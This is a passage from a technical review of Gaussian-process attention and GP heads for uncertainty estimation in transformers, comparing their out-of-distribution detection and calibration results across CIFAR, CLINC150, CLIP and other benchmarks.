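Chen and Li moved the results for softmax attention to an appendix because kernel attention did better in most of their tasks. Kernel attention did better in all six tasks above, but not on CIFAR-10 with data augmentation, where training uses randomly altered copies of each image.

| Training data, augmented | OOD data | Softmax | Kernel | Dropout | Laplace | SNGP | SGPA | Ensemble |
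|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.825 | 0.791 | 0.800 | 0.799 | 0.789 | 0.801 | 0.823 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.874 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.888 | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.920 |
| CIFAR-10 | mini-ImageNet | 0.838 | 0.815 | 0.828 | 0.827 | 0.813 | 0.832 | 0.856 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.678 | 0.690 | 0.705 | 0.692 | 0.681 | 0.706 | 0.717 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.765 | 0.757 | 0.797 | 0.816 | 0.762 | 0.812 | 0.846 |
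| CIFAR-100 | mini-ImageNet | 0.743 | 0.754 | 0.778 | 0.773 | 0.749 | 0.776 | 0.808 |
| Average | | 0.787 | 0.780 | 0.797 | 0.799 | 0.778 | 0.800 | 0.828 |

In the published ranking for these models, SGPA has the best average AUROC rank of the single networks, at 4.0. But on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, a single network with softmax attention reached an AUROC of 0.825, higher than SGPA's 0.801 and level with the ensemble of kernel-attention networks. The softmax network was also the most accurate classifier in the comparison, at 0.890, while SGPA reached 0.848 and the ensemble 0.865.

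SGPA did better than softmax attention on all three tasks for the CIFAR-100 models. Accuracy may also explain part of this difference. In each of the four settings (two datasets, with and without augmentation), the more accurate of the two networks also had the higher AUROC against the other CIFAR dataset. SGPA was more accurate by 3.5 and 4.1 percentage points without augmentation and by 1.7 points on augmented CIFAR-100, but less accurate by 4.2 points on augmented CIFAR-10.

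Comparing SGPA with plain kernel attention avoids most of this problem, because their accuracies differ by at most about one point. In this comparison, SGPA improved near-OOD detection by 0.029 and 0.036 without augmentation, and by 0.010 and 0.016 with it. The gain is consistent but small, and dropout achieved nearly the same improvement.

On average, SNGP performed about the same as plain kernel attention in both tables. But Ye and colleagues found that it clearly improved a softmax transformer's detection of house numbers, so the benefit of a GP head seems to depend on the network beneath it and on training details.

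### A test that uses the predictive variance

One experiment by Chen and Li does use the variance of the prediction as the OOD score. They trained transformers on ZINC, a dataset of molecules represented as graphs, to predict a numerical property of each molecule. To make the OOD set, they removed all the bonds from each test molecule and connected every pair of atoms that had not been bonded. The variance includes the spread of the sampled outputs, which combines the noise from all the layers.

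SGPA reached an AUROC of 0.897 over three runs, and dropout with kernel attention reached 0.880. This difference is smaller than either result's reported error. Dropout with softmax attention scored 0.457, which is below chance, so changing the attention kernel improved AUROC far more than adding the GP did. An ensemble of ordinary networks outperformed all three methods, with an AUROC of 0.978.

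The rewired molecules are also drastically different from the originals. A molecule with 23 atoms and 25 bonds has 253 pairs of atoms, so its rewired version has 228 bonds. Counting the bonds would separate the two sets almost perfectly. The experiment shows that the variance can respond to a drastic change, but not that it can pick out an unfamiliar molecule with a plausible structure.

### Calibration and robustness under shift

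SGPA's strongest results are in calibration. On CIFAR-10 without augmentation, it reduced the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of kernel attention from 1.34 to 0.70 and its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.208 to 0.059, at almost the same accuracy. On IMDB, a dataset of film reviews, ECE fell from 0.052 to 0.022 and accuracy rose from 0.882 to 0.888.

With augmentation, SGPA's lead over the alternatives mostly disappeared. ECE on CIFAR-10 was 0.009 for SGPA and 0.012 for dropout. On CIFAR-100, SGPA's 0.036 was worse than temperature scaling (0.030), dropout (0.023) and the Laplace approximation (0.020). Augmentation already limits overfitting, as Chen and Li point out, so SGPA had less overconfidence to correct.

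The temperature-scaling baseline may also be weaker than it should be. On the film reviews, it left NLL and ECE unchanged to four decimal places, even though the network was overconfident enough for other methods to improve both. Either the fitted temperature was almost exactly 1 or the correction did not take effect.

CIFAR-10-C applies 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and compression, to the CIFAR-10 test images at five levels of severity. The corruptions don't change the correct labels, so the dataset tests robustness under shift rather than OOD detection. The table gives results at the highest severity. For comparison, a model that assigned equal probability to all ten classes would have an NLL of 2.30.

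| Model | Accuracy | NLL | Accuracy, augmented | NLL, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 0.535 | 5.26 | 0.650 | 2.58 |
| Kernel attention | 0.486 | 4.50 | 0.581 | 1.58 |
| Dropout | 0.498 | 3.11 | 0.575 | 1.50 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.483 | 2.15 | 0.582 | 1.45 |
| SNGP | 0.501 | 2.53 | 0.571 | 1.47 |
| SGPA | 0.483 | 2.38 | 0.571 | 1.51 |

Without augmentation, SGPA greatly reduced the NLL penalty from confident errors, though its NLL was still slightly worse than a uniform guess would give. With augmentation, four of the methods had almost the same NLL. Softmax attention was the most accurate under heavy corruption in both cases, even though without augmentation its accuracy on clean images was 3.5 points below SGPA's. It was also by far the most overconfident, so the choice of model here depends on whether the user needs correct labels or reliable probabilities.

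The CoLA grammar dataset comes with a shift set of 516 sentences. Chen and Li scored models on it with the Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect classification. SGPA scored 22.9, kernel attention 18.6, softmax attention 19.5 and SNGP 23.6, with reported errors of about 1.6 to 2.0. SGPA's NLL of 0.95 was much better than kernel attention's 2.36. But a model that gave every sentence a 50% chance of being grammatical would have an NLL of 0.69, and only the Laplace approximation, at 0.63, did better.

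### Correlated GP attention and the choice of score

Bui and colleagues tested the sparse version of correlated GP attention on networks with the same depth, width and number of tokens as Chen and Li's five-layer CIFAR-10 model. They used four OOD sets: textures, a cropped and a resized version of LSUN (a collection of scene photographs), and crops from Tiny ImageNet. They did not include CIFAR-100, the usual near-OOD set.

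They computed four scores for each image: the top probability, the entropy, the energy, and KL matching, which compares the predicted probabilities with a typical set of probabilities for each class. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over the four OOD sets.

| Score | Symmetric kernel, no GP | Asymmetric kernel, no GP | SGPA | Sparse correlated GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL matching | 63.80 | 64.72 | 64.82 | 67.31 |
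| Top probability | 69.39 | 69.51 | 68.63 | 69.18 |
| Entropy | 69.82 | 70.01 | 69.16 | 69.91 |
| Energy | 72.83 | 76.15 | 77.78 | 77.70 |
| Average as published | 68.21 | 70.10 | 70.09 | 70.27 |
| Average of the four rows | 68.96 | 70.10 | 70.10 | 71.03 |

Correlated GP attention leads both SGPA and asymmetric kernel attention without a GP by less than 0.2 percentage points in the published averages, but averaging the individual rows gives a lead of 0.9 points. About two thirds of that larger lead comes from KL matching, the weakest of the four scores for every model. Bui and colleagues don't report the spread between runs, so even the larger lead could be noise.

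The choice of score mattered more than the choice of attention design. Switching from entropy to energy raised AUROC by 3.0 to 8.6 points, depending on the model. With entropy as the score, the best and worst attention designs were only 0.9 points apart.

The choice of score also changes whether SGPA beats its natural control, the symmetric kernel without a GP. SGPA was 0.7 points worse with entropy, the score that Chen and Li used, but 5.0 points better with energy. Energy, unlike entropy, reflects the overall level of the logits, so GP attention may make that level differ more between familiar and unfamiliar images. An asymmetric kernel alone achieved about two thirds of the 5.0-point gain, at 76.15.

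Correlated attention passes only its mean to the next layer, so the variance cannot explain its result. Its benefit at test time must come from the learned features or the regulariser used in training.

On CIFAR-10-C, Bui and colleagues found a larger advantage in calibration. Averaged over the corruptions, NLL was 1.52 for exact correlated attention, 1.79 for the sparse version, 2.59 for the symmetric kernel without a GP and 2.63 for SGPA. Exact correlated attention was slightly less accurate than SGPA (58.6% against 59.7%). The published average for the sparse version is 61.7%, but its results for the four families of corruption imply about 61.0%.

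On the CoLA shift set, exact correlated attention had a Matthews correlation of 27.0 and an NLL of 0.75, compared with 22.5 and 0.88 for SGPA. The sparse version of correlated attention scored 25.4 but had an NLL of 2.24, so many of its errors were very confident. Exact correlated attention scored slightly higher on the shifted sentences than on the ordinary test set (26.5), but a difference that small on 516 sentences is little evidence of robustness.

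### KEP-SVGP and the difference between errors and unfamiliar inputs

Chen and colleagues tested KEP-SVGP, the design based on singular vectors, on in-distribution, distribution-shift and out-of-distribution (OOD) benchmarks. They list failure prediction and OOD detection as separate uses of an uncertainty estimate. AUROC can be used to evaluate both, but the groups of inputs being compared are different. For failure prediction, uncertainty should be higher on familiar inputs that the model misclassifies than on those it gets right. For OOD detection, uncertainty should be higher on OOD inputs than on all familiar ones, including those the model misclassifies.

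Suppose a model gives an uncertainty score of 0.1 to 80 in-distribution images that it classifies correctly and 0.9 to 20 that it misclassifies. Its AUROC for failure prediction is 1. If we add 100 OOD images, half with a score of 0.1 and half with 0.9, the AUROC for OOD detection is only 0.65, because half of the OOD images have the same score as the correctly classified images.

A blurred or ambiguous photograph that the model is likely to misclassify should get a high score in failure prediction, but the same score is a false alarm in OOD detection. KEP-SVGP's results on familiar or shifted data therefore don't show how well it detects OOD inputs, even when the metric has the same name.

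### Random-feature attention without a detection test

Mahfoozi and colleagues evaluated RFF-GPA on three image datasets and three text datasets, with five runs each. They report accuracy and calibration but no AUROC for OOD detection, so it is not known whether this design detects unfamiliar inputs better than ordinary attention.

On clean CIFAR-10, RFF-GPA outperformed softmax attention, with an accuracy of 0.759 against 0.715, an NLL of 0.71 against 0.84 and an ECE of 0.046 against 0.065. At the highest severity of CIFAR-10-C, it was still ahead, with an accuracy of 0.514 against 0.503, an NLL of 1.61 against 1.72 and an ECE of 0.160 against 0.209, but its accuracy lead shrank from 4.4 percentage points to 1.1.

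The asymmetric version, RFF-CGP, was more accurate than softmax attention on clean images (0.737) but less accurate at every level of corruption. On text, the benefit varied. On 20 Newsgroups, a dataset of online posts sorted by topic, an ordinary transformer with temperature scaling had a better NLL than RFF-GPA (1.22 versus 1.32), but RFF-GPA was more accurate.

The corruption tests omit both temperature scaling and dropout. They therefore do not show whether RFF-GPA calibrates better under shift than these simpler methods.

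Mahfoozi and colleagues examined the GP variance directly in their local-noise demonstration on a photograph of a bird. They averaged the final layer's variance over four heads and 30 pairs of passes. Each pair used the same random features for the clean and altered images, which removes one source of random variation from the comparison. But a detector has to compare different photographs rather than two versions of one, and some clean photographs may have a higher variance than the altered bird image.

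### Different results when others rerun SGPA

Bui et al. and Mahfoozi et al. both retrained SGPA as a baseline, and their results differ greatly from Chen and Li's original results. On clean CIFAR-10, Mahfoozi et al. measured an accuracy of 0.665, compared with Chen and Li's 0.779. The table compares all three sets of results on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over the corruptions, for models trained without augmentation.

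| | Chen and Li | Bui and colleagues | Mahfoozi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGPA, accuracy | 0.602 | 0.597 | 0.527 |
| SGPA, NLL | 1.59 | 2.63 | 1.42 |
| SGPA, ECE | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Network without a GP, NLL | 3.04 (kernel) | 2.59 (kernel) | 1.29 (softmax) |

Compared with softmax attention, GP attention roughly halved the NLL in the original experiments, barely changed it in the first rerun and slightly raised it in the second. Much of the disagreement comes from the softmax baselines. Chen and Li's softmax network had an NLL of 2.29 on clean CIFAR-10 images, about the same as a uniform guess, while the one trained by Mahfoozi and colleagues had an NLL of 0.84 at a similar accuracy. SGPA improves much more on a badly overconfident network than on one that is already fairly well calibrated.

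Differences in set-up probably explain the low accuracy in the second rerun:

- **Starting point.** Chen and Li began SGPA from a partly trained network. Mahfoozi and colleagues do not mention such a start and instead phased in the penalty on the GP gradually.
- **Number of tokens.** Mahfoozi and colleagues used 256 tokens per image instead of 64. Because kernel attention adds up its values, four times as many tokens can greatly change the size of its output.
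- **Reading out the answer.** Chen and Li averaged the final vectors of all the tokens. Mahfoozi and colleagues used a single extra token whose final vector goes to the classifier. If the noise in 64 tokens is independent, averaging them divides its variance by 64, whereas a single token keeps all the noise from its own last layer.

The number of global keys is unlikely to explain the gap. Mahfoozi and colleagues used 16 per head instead of 32, but Chen and Li also tried 16 and still reached 0.779. A generally weaker network explains only part of the gap, because softmax attention scored about 3 percentage points lower in Mahfoozi and colleagues' paper than in Chen and Li's, while SGPA scored 11 points lower. Nobody has changed these settings one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

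The first rerun is harder to explain because its accuracy matches the original. But definitions of ECE vary. Chen and Li first computed it over all class probabilities, then over the top class alone in a revised version of their paper. If a ten-class model gives its top class 0.06 too much probability and the other nine classes together 0.06 too little, the top-class error is 0.06, but the average error over all ten classes is only 0.012.

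The revised paper probably contains both kinds of figure. It gives an ECE of 0.059 for SGPA with 32 global keys and 0.012 with 16, although the 16-key model has the worse NLL. This is not evidence that fewer keys improve calibration.

But the older definition would tend to make ECE smaller, and the first rerun's ECE is nearly three times larger than the original. NLL, which has only one definition, also rose, from 1.59 to 2.63. The retrained SGPA must have given more confident wrong answers. Bui and colleagues say they used the published settings but don't state how many random passes they averaged for each prediction.

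Some of the ECE values are doubtful. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, which can't exceed its error rate. The retrained SGPA has an ECE of 0.49 and an error rate of 0.40. Chen and Li's softmax network on augmented CIFAR-10 has an ECE of 0.153 and an error rate of 0.110. For their ECEs to exceed their error rates, both models would have to be underconfident on a sizeable share of images, which is unlikely given their high NLLs. Comparisons of ECE between these papers therefore deserve little weight.

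These discrepancies also make it harder to judge how much correlated GP attention improves on SGPA. Its NLL of 1.52 on CIFAR-10-C is far better than the 2.63 of the retrained SGPA, but only slightly better than the 1.59 that Chen and Li originally reported for SGPA.

### The comparison that would isolate the variance

Training networks of the same depth and width is a sensible way to test an attention layer, because larger differences in architecture could hide its effect. In the SGPA experiments, comparing SGPA with plain kernel attention isolates the GP better than comparing it with softmax attention, because the softmax comparison also includes the change of kernel. But the GP affects both training and prediction, since its noise and penalty alter the learned weights and its variance adds noise to each test prediction.

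One could separate these effects without any new training by scoring the same images in three ways with a trained SGPA network: by entropy with sampling, by entropy with only the means passed from layer to layer, and by the variance of the attention outputs. If the first two scores detected OOD images equally well, the benefit would come from training and not from the variance at test time. If the third did best, the usual entropy score would be losing useful information. None of the four GP-attention papers reports this comparison for images.

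The networks are also weak image classifiers. The best AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 in Chen and Li's experiments was 0.826, from the SGPA ensemble with augmentation. A Wide ResNet with no GP reached 0.893 on the same pair in the later SNGP tests. Replacing the small transformer with a better image network therefore improved detection more than GP attention did in any of these experiments.

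## Tests on pretrained language and vision models

Nearly all transformers in use start from pretrained weights. A developer trains a large network on a broad collection of text or images, and other people fine-tune it on a smaller labelled dataset. Unlike SGPA, a GP head can use these weights, so most tests on pretrained models use GP heads. GP heads succeeded most clearly in a 2020 test on chatbot requests. Later gains were smaller, and pretraining probably did more for OOD detection than the GP.

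### Out-of-scope requests to a chatbot

CLINC150 is a dataset of short requests to a digital assistant. It covers 150 services and also includes requests that none of them can handle. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (2019), which introduced the dataset, found that every method it tested did poorly at recognising these out-of-scope requests. This included BERT, an early pretrained language model, even though it did better than other methods on the in-scope requests.

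In the original SNGP paper, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 150 sentences per service, with no out-of-scope examples. They then tested whether it could pick out 1,500 out-of-scope requests. They averaged each figure over ten runs.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 96.5% | 0.897 | 0.757 |
| Spectral normalization only | 95.4% | 0.922 | 0.733 |
| GP head only | 95.9% | 0.941 | 0.831 |
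| Both (SNGP) | 96.6% | 0.969 | 0.880 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96.1% | 0.938 | 0.799 |
| Ensemble of ten | 97.5% | 0.964 | 0.862 |
| Ensemble of ten SNGP models | 97.4% | 0.973 | 0.910 |

With ordinary BERT, a random out-of-scope request gets a lower OOD score than a random in-scope one about 10% of the time. SNGP reduces this to 3% without losing accuracy. Its AUROC differs from the ensemble's by 0.005, which is within the reported spread of 0.01. SNGP takes 17 milliseconds per request, compared with 10 for ordinary BERT and 84 for the ensemble.

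The 2022 paper by Liu and colleagues gives the same figures to the last digit, so it reports the same experiment rather than a replication. Its calibration results are hard to interpret. Ordinary BERT has an NLL of 3.56 despite its high accuracy. If that average covered only in-scope requests, each error would have to add about 100 to the summed loss, which means BERT gave the right answer a probability of about $10^{-44}$. Liu and colleagues measured calibration on in-scope and out-of-scope requests together, but the out-of-scope requests have no correct label among the 150 services.

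The success of spectral normalization here is surprising. Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformer Predictions for Misclassification Detection*, point out that SNGP normalizes only the matrix just before a transformer's output layer. The attention layers remain unconstrained, so the theory of distance preservation does not cover most of the network. Normalization may still help because the GP head has a fixed length-scale, and limiting the last matrix limits how many length-scales apart the features can lie.

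The July 2026 review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* still counts SNGP among the strongest single-model methods and says it matches an ensemble in calibration and OOD detection. The CLINC150 result supports this, but the near-OOD image tests support it less, since the ensemble's AUROC was higher by 0.012 for CIFAR-10 models and by 0.016 for CIFAR-100 models. The review adds that SNGP does not capture the uncertainty that comes from training runs reaching different solutions. An ensemble of SNGP models captures some of it and has the highest AUROC in the table.

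### Finding errors in text classification

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested SNGP on detecting a model's own errors, not OOD inputs. They fine-tuned ELECTRA, a pretrained language model with 110 million parameters, on three text datasets. For each method, they ranked the predictions from most to least certain and measured the area under the curve of accumulated errors. Lower values are better because the area is smaller when errors come late in the ranking.

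| Method | Paraphrases (MRPC) | Film reviews (SST-2) | Grammar (CoLA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 22.3 | 17.9 | 49.5 |
| SNGP | 14.5 | 16.1 | 52.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 13.7 | 13.1 | 41.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance with spectral normalization | 13.4 | 11.8 | 40.1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 14.4 | 14.0 | 43.0 |
| Ensemble | 13.0 | 12.1 | 43.7 |

SNGP clearly beat the top-probability baseline only on paraphrases, where the baseline's results varied widely between runs. SNGP's lead on film reviews was smaller than the spread in either method's results. The Mahalanobis distance did better than SNGP on all three datasets. Both methods measure distance in the network's final features, so the GP had no advantage here over the simpler distance.

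SNGP did very poorly at finding errors in named-entity recognition, where the model labels each word as part of a name or not. It scored 56.4 on individual words, compared with 6.1 for the top probability (lower is better). Vazhentsev and colleagues attribute this to SNGP's design, which assumes one label per input.

### GP heads on larger models

*Plex* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022) tested GP heads on larger models. The language models were T5 models with up to 880 million parameters, and the vision models were transformers with up to 325 million parameters, pretrained on up to 4 billion images.

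The tested models combined BatchEnsemble with a new last layer. BatchEnsemble adds several sets of small weight adjustments to one network, forming an ensemble that uses less compute and memory than separate networks would. The last layer was either an SNGP-style GP head or a heteroscedastic layer, which models how noisy the labels are for each input. BatchEnsemble with the GP head ranked best on average over 54 language measures, while the best model over 139 vision measures used the heteroscedastic layer instead.

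The GP head seems to have added little. On sentence-pair inference and on NaLUE, a collection of chatbot requests that includes relabelled CLINC150 data, BatchEnsemble with the GP head did only slightly better than BatchEnsemble alone, and both beat a full ensemble. On toxic comments, Monte Carlo dropout did best. The overall rankings combine OOD detection with accuracy, calibration, robustness and other tasks, so they are weak evidence about OOD detection itself.

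On ImageNet, adding the GP head only during fine-tuning worked about as well as having it during pretraining too, so a user can add the head to an existing pretrained model. BatchEnsemble, however, worked better when it was present from the start.

Tran and colleagues also found that the AUROC for detecting unknown classes, with the top probability as the score, had a correlation of 0.99 with how well the models predicted their pretraining data. They suggest that good prediction may matter more for this task than good uncertainty estimates. However, the models differ greatly in size and training data, and these differences could hide a modest benefit from the last layer.

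For calibration, however, the choice of uncertainty method mattered more than model size in language, and the medium-sized Plex model was better calibrated on average than a large model without Plex's changes. A GP head may therefore be worth adding to improve calibration even if it barely improves detection.

These models are now old and, for language models, small. Two methods from 2026 leave the pretrained network frozen and add uncertainty estimation around it.

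### A transformer as a chain of Gaussian steps

In *Diffusion-Inspired Reconfiguration of Transformers for Uncertainty Calibration*, published in February 2026, Dao, Pham and colleagues address a gap in GP attention. An attention layer can output a Gaussian, but the feed-forward network that follows it is deterministic, which interrupts the chain of random steps. Their method, DIRECTOR, works as follows:

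1. Regroup the layers. A transformer block normally runs attention and then a feed-forward network. DIRECTOR moves the boundaries between blocks so that each one ends with attention. The computation itself does not change.
2. Treat the output of each regrouped block as a Gaussian. The block takes features $X_t$ and gives a mean $m_t$ and a covariance $\sigma_t$ for the next features $X_{t-1}$, with $t$ counting down to zero at the last block.
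3. Freeze the original network and train one smaller network to imitate all the steps. It receives the features and the step number, and returns a mean $m_\theta$ and a variance $\sigma_\theta$ for each feature.
4. For a new input, draw samples step by step from the smaller network and pass the final features to the classifier.

This resembles a diffusion model, which generates an image from noise through many random steps that all use the same network. When the original uses KEP-SVGP attention, the loss for the smaller network is

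$$0.5\,\lVert m_\theta-m_t\rVert^2+0.2\,\lVert\sigma_\theta^{1/2}-L_t\rVert^2+0.3\,\ell,$$

where $L_t$ is a matrix square root of $\sigma_t$, $\ell$ is the ordinary classification loss, and the first two terms are averages over the steps.

This construction weakens the link between variance and distance from the training data. An ordinary neural network outputs the variance $\sigma_\theta$, so no GP formula makes it rise far from that data. The network is also trained to match KEP-SVGP's variance, which is low for tokens outside the learned directions.

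DIRECTOR's experiments test OOD detection only on seven-layer vision transformers that Dao and colleagues trained themselves on CIFAR data. They call these models pretrained because the training came before the reconfiguration. The table gives AUROC in percent for CIFAR-10 models, computed from the class probabilities, not from the variance along the chain.

| Original model | CIFAR-100, before | CIFAR-100, after | House numbers, before | House numbers, after |
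|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 76.3 | 78.6 | 87.1 | 83.2 |
| KEP-SVGP in the last layer | 77.9 | 79.3 | 75.3 | 90.7 |
| KEP-SVGP in the last two layers | 77.7 | 79.4 | 88.3 | 92.1 |
| KEP-SVGP in all seven layers | 76.2 | 79.1 | 77.2 | 79.3 |

Near-OOD detection improved in every case by 1.4 to 2.9 points, which is more than the reported errors. The results on house numbers are too noisy to interpret, with errors of up to 21 points. For the ordinary transformer, detection got worse on LSUN scenes, from 88.4 to 84.0.

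Better classification may explain part of the near-OOD gain. DIRECTOR raised the ordinary transformer's accuracy from 83.8% to 85.7%. Plain distillation, which trains the same small network to copy the original's outputs, gave 84.8%, so about half of the accuracy gain came without the Gaussian steps.

A last-layer Laplace approximation reached 77.3 on CIFAR-100 and 89.5 on house numbers, while SGPA reached only 73.4 and 61.6. The published dropout results, including the errors, are identical to the ordinary transformer's on all three OOD sets, which looks like a copying mistake.

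The tests on models that others had pretrained at scale measured only accuracy and calibration. One model was an 86-million-parameter vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. DIRECTOR reduced its ECE from 18.0% to 1.6%, while accuracy fell from 97.9% to 97.2%.

That improvement is less impressive than it looks. With an error rate of only 2.1%, the original model must have been underconfident, with an average confidence of around 80%, and temperature scaling can often correct such uniform underconfidence. Dao and colleagues found that DIRECTOR still did better than temperature scaling on the small CIFAR-10 models, but they don't report that comparison for the large model.

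### One-class Gaussian processes on CLIP features

CLIP is a pretrained model that maps images and captions into a shared space, where a picture of a dog lies near the words "a photo of a dog". It can classify images without further training by finding the class description closest to each image. *GP-Adapter* (Saito, Ogata and Hiroi, 2026) adds GPs to a frozen CLIP model.

Each class gets two GPs, one fitted to up to 16 labelled images and the other to seven text descriptions of the class. Every example has the target value 1, and there are no negative examples. The image GP uses a squared-exponential kernel, so its mean falls towards zero away from the class's images. The text GP uses a dot product, which is how CLIP normally compares images with text. The method then combines the two means, with weights of 0.15 for images and 0.85 for text.

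A softmax turns the combined means into class probabilities. If $v_{\max}$ and $v_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest variances across the classes, the confidence is

$$\max_c p(y=c\mid x)\left(1+\frac{v_{\max}-v_{\min}}{v_{\max}+v_{\min}}\right),$$

and a low value suggests an OOD image. A familiar image should be close to one class and far from the others, so its variances should differ widely. With variances from 0.2 to 1, the factor in parentheses is 1.67. An unfamiliar image should be far from every class, and with variances from 0.9 to 1 the factor is only 1.05.

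However, the factor does not necessarily fall to 1, even for a very distant image. Each class has its own fitted prior variance, which is larger if its example images differ more from one another, so the classes' variances differ even far from all the examples.

Saito and colleagues used ImageNet as the training distribution. Their OOD sets contained plants and animals, scenes (two sets), and textures. The table gives the average AUROC in percent. MCM is a simple score that uses CLIP's class probabilities, and LoCoOp learns better text prompts by gradient descent.

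| Method | Labelled images per class | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | ImageNet, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 0 | 90.76 | 94.48 |
| GP-Adapter | 16 | 92.12 | 96.95 |
| LoCoOp | 16 | 92.85 | 96.97 |
| GP-Adapter with LoCoOp | 16 | 93.58 | 96.91 |

On the full ImageNet, adding GPs to CLIP improved detection by 1.4 points but used 16,000 labelled images. Most of the gain came from the plant and animal images and the texture images. GP-Adapter was slightly worse than MCM on one of the scene sets. With four or fewer images per class, it did no better than MCM overall.

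LoCoOp did better than GP-Adapter on the full ImageNet with the same number of labels. Combining the two methods improved results on the full ImageNet but not with 100 classes. Saito and colleagues also compared the confidence with and without the variance factor. The factor improved GP-Adapter alone only modestly, so the means probably account for much of the 1.4-point difference. It helped more when GP-Adapter was combined with CoOp, an earlier prompt-learning method.

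The combined result also depends on a constraint in fitting the image GPs. Because every target is 1, the marginal likelihood is higher for length-scales so long that the GP treats all the examples as alike. Saito and colleagues therefore reject any length-scale whose log marginal likelihood exceeds −5. Without this cap, the combined AUROC was 92.93, only slightly above the 92.85 of LoCoOp alone. In their tests, the default cap and image weight scored best on the OOD sets. If they chose the defaults for that reason, the reported gain is biased upward.

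### The gain from pretraining alone

Detecting CIFAR-10 images with a CIFAR-100 classifier allows a rough comparison. In 2022 tests by Liu and colleagues, SNGP raised the AUROC of a Wide ResNet without pretraining from 0.795 to 0.798, while an ensemble reached 0.814.

*Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) used no GP. It took vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-100. It scored inputs by their top class probability and by the Mahalanobis distance in the final features. Even a transformer pretrained without labels had a significantly higher AUROC than the previous best method for this pair of datasets, and the gain was much larger than SNGP's 0.003.

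More recent results, such as LRFormer's gain from ImageNet weights, also suggest that pretraining helps. In the 2026 comparison by Saito and colleagues, MCM scored 90.76 without using any labelled images, well above the 80.64 they quote for the top probability of a fine-tuned classifier. The models in these comparisons differ in more than their pretraining. *Combining pre-trained Vision Transformers and CIDER for Out Of Domain Detection* (2023) also found that pretrained transformers did well, and lists the architecture, the pretraining and the number of parameters as possible causes.

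Pretraining also changes what the test measures. ImageNet-21k contains many kinds of animals and vehicles, so pretraining on it covers objects like those in CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 images are then new only relative to the fine-tuning data. A high AUROC shows that the network can separate kinds of objects that were in its pretraining data, and this result may not carry over to objects that were not.

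Tran and colleagues found that their vision models tended to be less reliable on data unlike the photographs used in pretraining, such as aerial images and microscope slides of tissue. A GP might help more in such fields, but the features it receives would also be less informative.

The main evidence that a GP can help after pretraining comes from CLINC150, where SNGP raised the AUROC of a pretrained BERT by 0.072. BERT's pretraining was modest by current standards, though, and the gain would probably be smaller with a stronger language model.

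### Generative language models

There is little evidence on GP layers in large generative language models. The nearest test in Plex used a GP head on T5, which generates text, but the output for each chatbot request was only three tokens, naming the type of service, the provider and the action. DIRECTOR's nearest test used Qwen-2.5, a generative model with 494 million parameters, fine-tuned to label film reviews as positive or negative. Dao and colleagues replaced only its last three blocks. ECE fell from 5.9% to 5.5%, and they report no OOD detection results for this model. Neither experiment tested free-form text generation, and both models are much smaller than today's leading systems.

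SNGP would be harder to use in a larger generative model, which chooses each token from a vocabulary that may contain 100,000 entries. With SNGP's usual 1,024 features, a separate covariance matrix for each entry would take about 400 gigabytes, so the entries would have to share one. The head would also return a variance for every token, and the user would have to combine these into a score for the whole request. A simple average might miss an unfamiliar question if the answer is made of very common words.

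The amount of training data is a deeper problem, because SNGP computes its covariance in a pass over the training set, which can run to trillions of tokens for a large language model. Li and colleagues' objection implies that so much varied text could drive the variance towards zero everywhere. Fitting the covariance on a small fine-tuning set would avoid this, but the variance would then measure distance from that set alone, so ordinary requests that the model handles well could look unfamiliar.

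## Comparison with simpler detectors on shared benchmarks

A Gaussian process is one way to measure how far an input's features lie from the training data. Simpler detectors leave the trained network unchanged, store a summary of its training features, and compute a distance or density for each new input. Some of these scores are closely related to GP variance. OpenOOD, the main shared benchmark, does not report results for any GP method, and the independent studies that do include one have mixed results.

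### Distances and densities in feature space

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a feature vector lies from a class average, in units of how much the training features vary in each direction. Let $h(x)$ be the network's final feature vector, $\mu_c$ the average feature vector of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the training features around their class averages. The OOD score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

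$$d^2(x)=\min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_c)$$

Suppose a single class is centred at zero and has two uncorrelated features with variances 1 and 0.01. A vector of length 3 scores 9 if it points along the first feature and 900 if it points along the second, because in the second case it is 30 standard deviations from the centre.

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) describes how the original 2018 Mahalanobis detector slightly alters each input to sharpen the contrast between familiar and OOD inputs, measures the distance in several layers, and combines these distances with a classifier fitted to examples of both kinds. Many later users keep only the distance in the final layer, which requires no OOD data. Two papers can therefore both report a "Mahalanobis" result when only one of the detectors was fitted using OOD examples.

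The relative Mahalanobis distance is the usual squared Mahalanobis distance minus the squared distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features. Variation unrelated to the classes adds about the same amount to both terms, so it mostly cancels. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2025 variant by Müller and Hein that normalizes the features first. Rescaling every feature vector to length 1 keeps long vectors from looking distant merely because they are long, but it also hides inputs that differ from the training data only in length.

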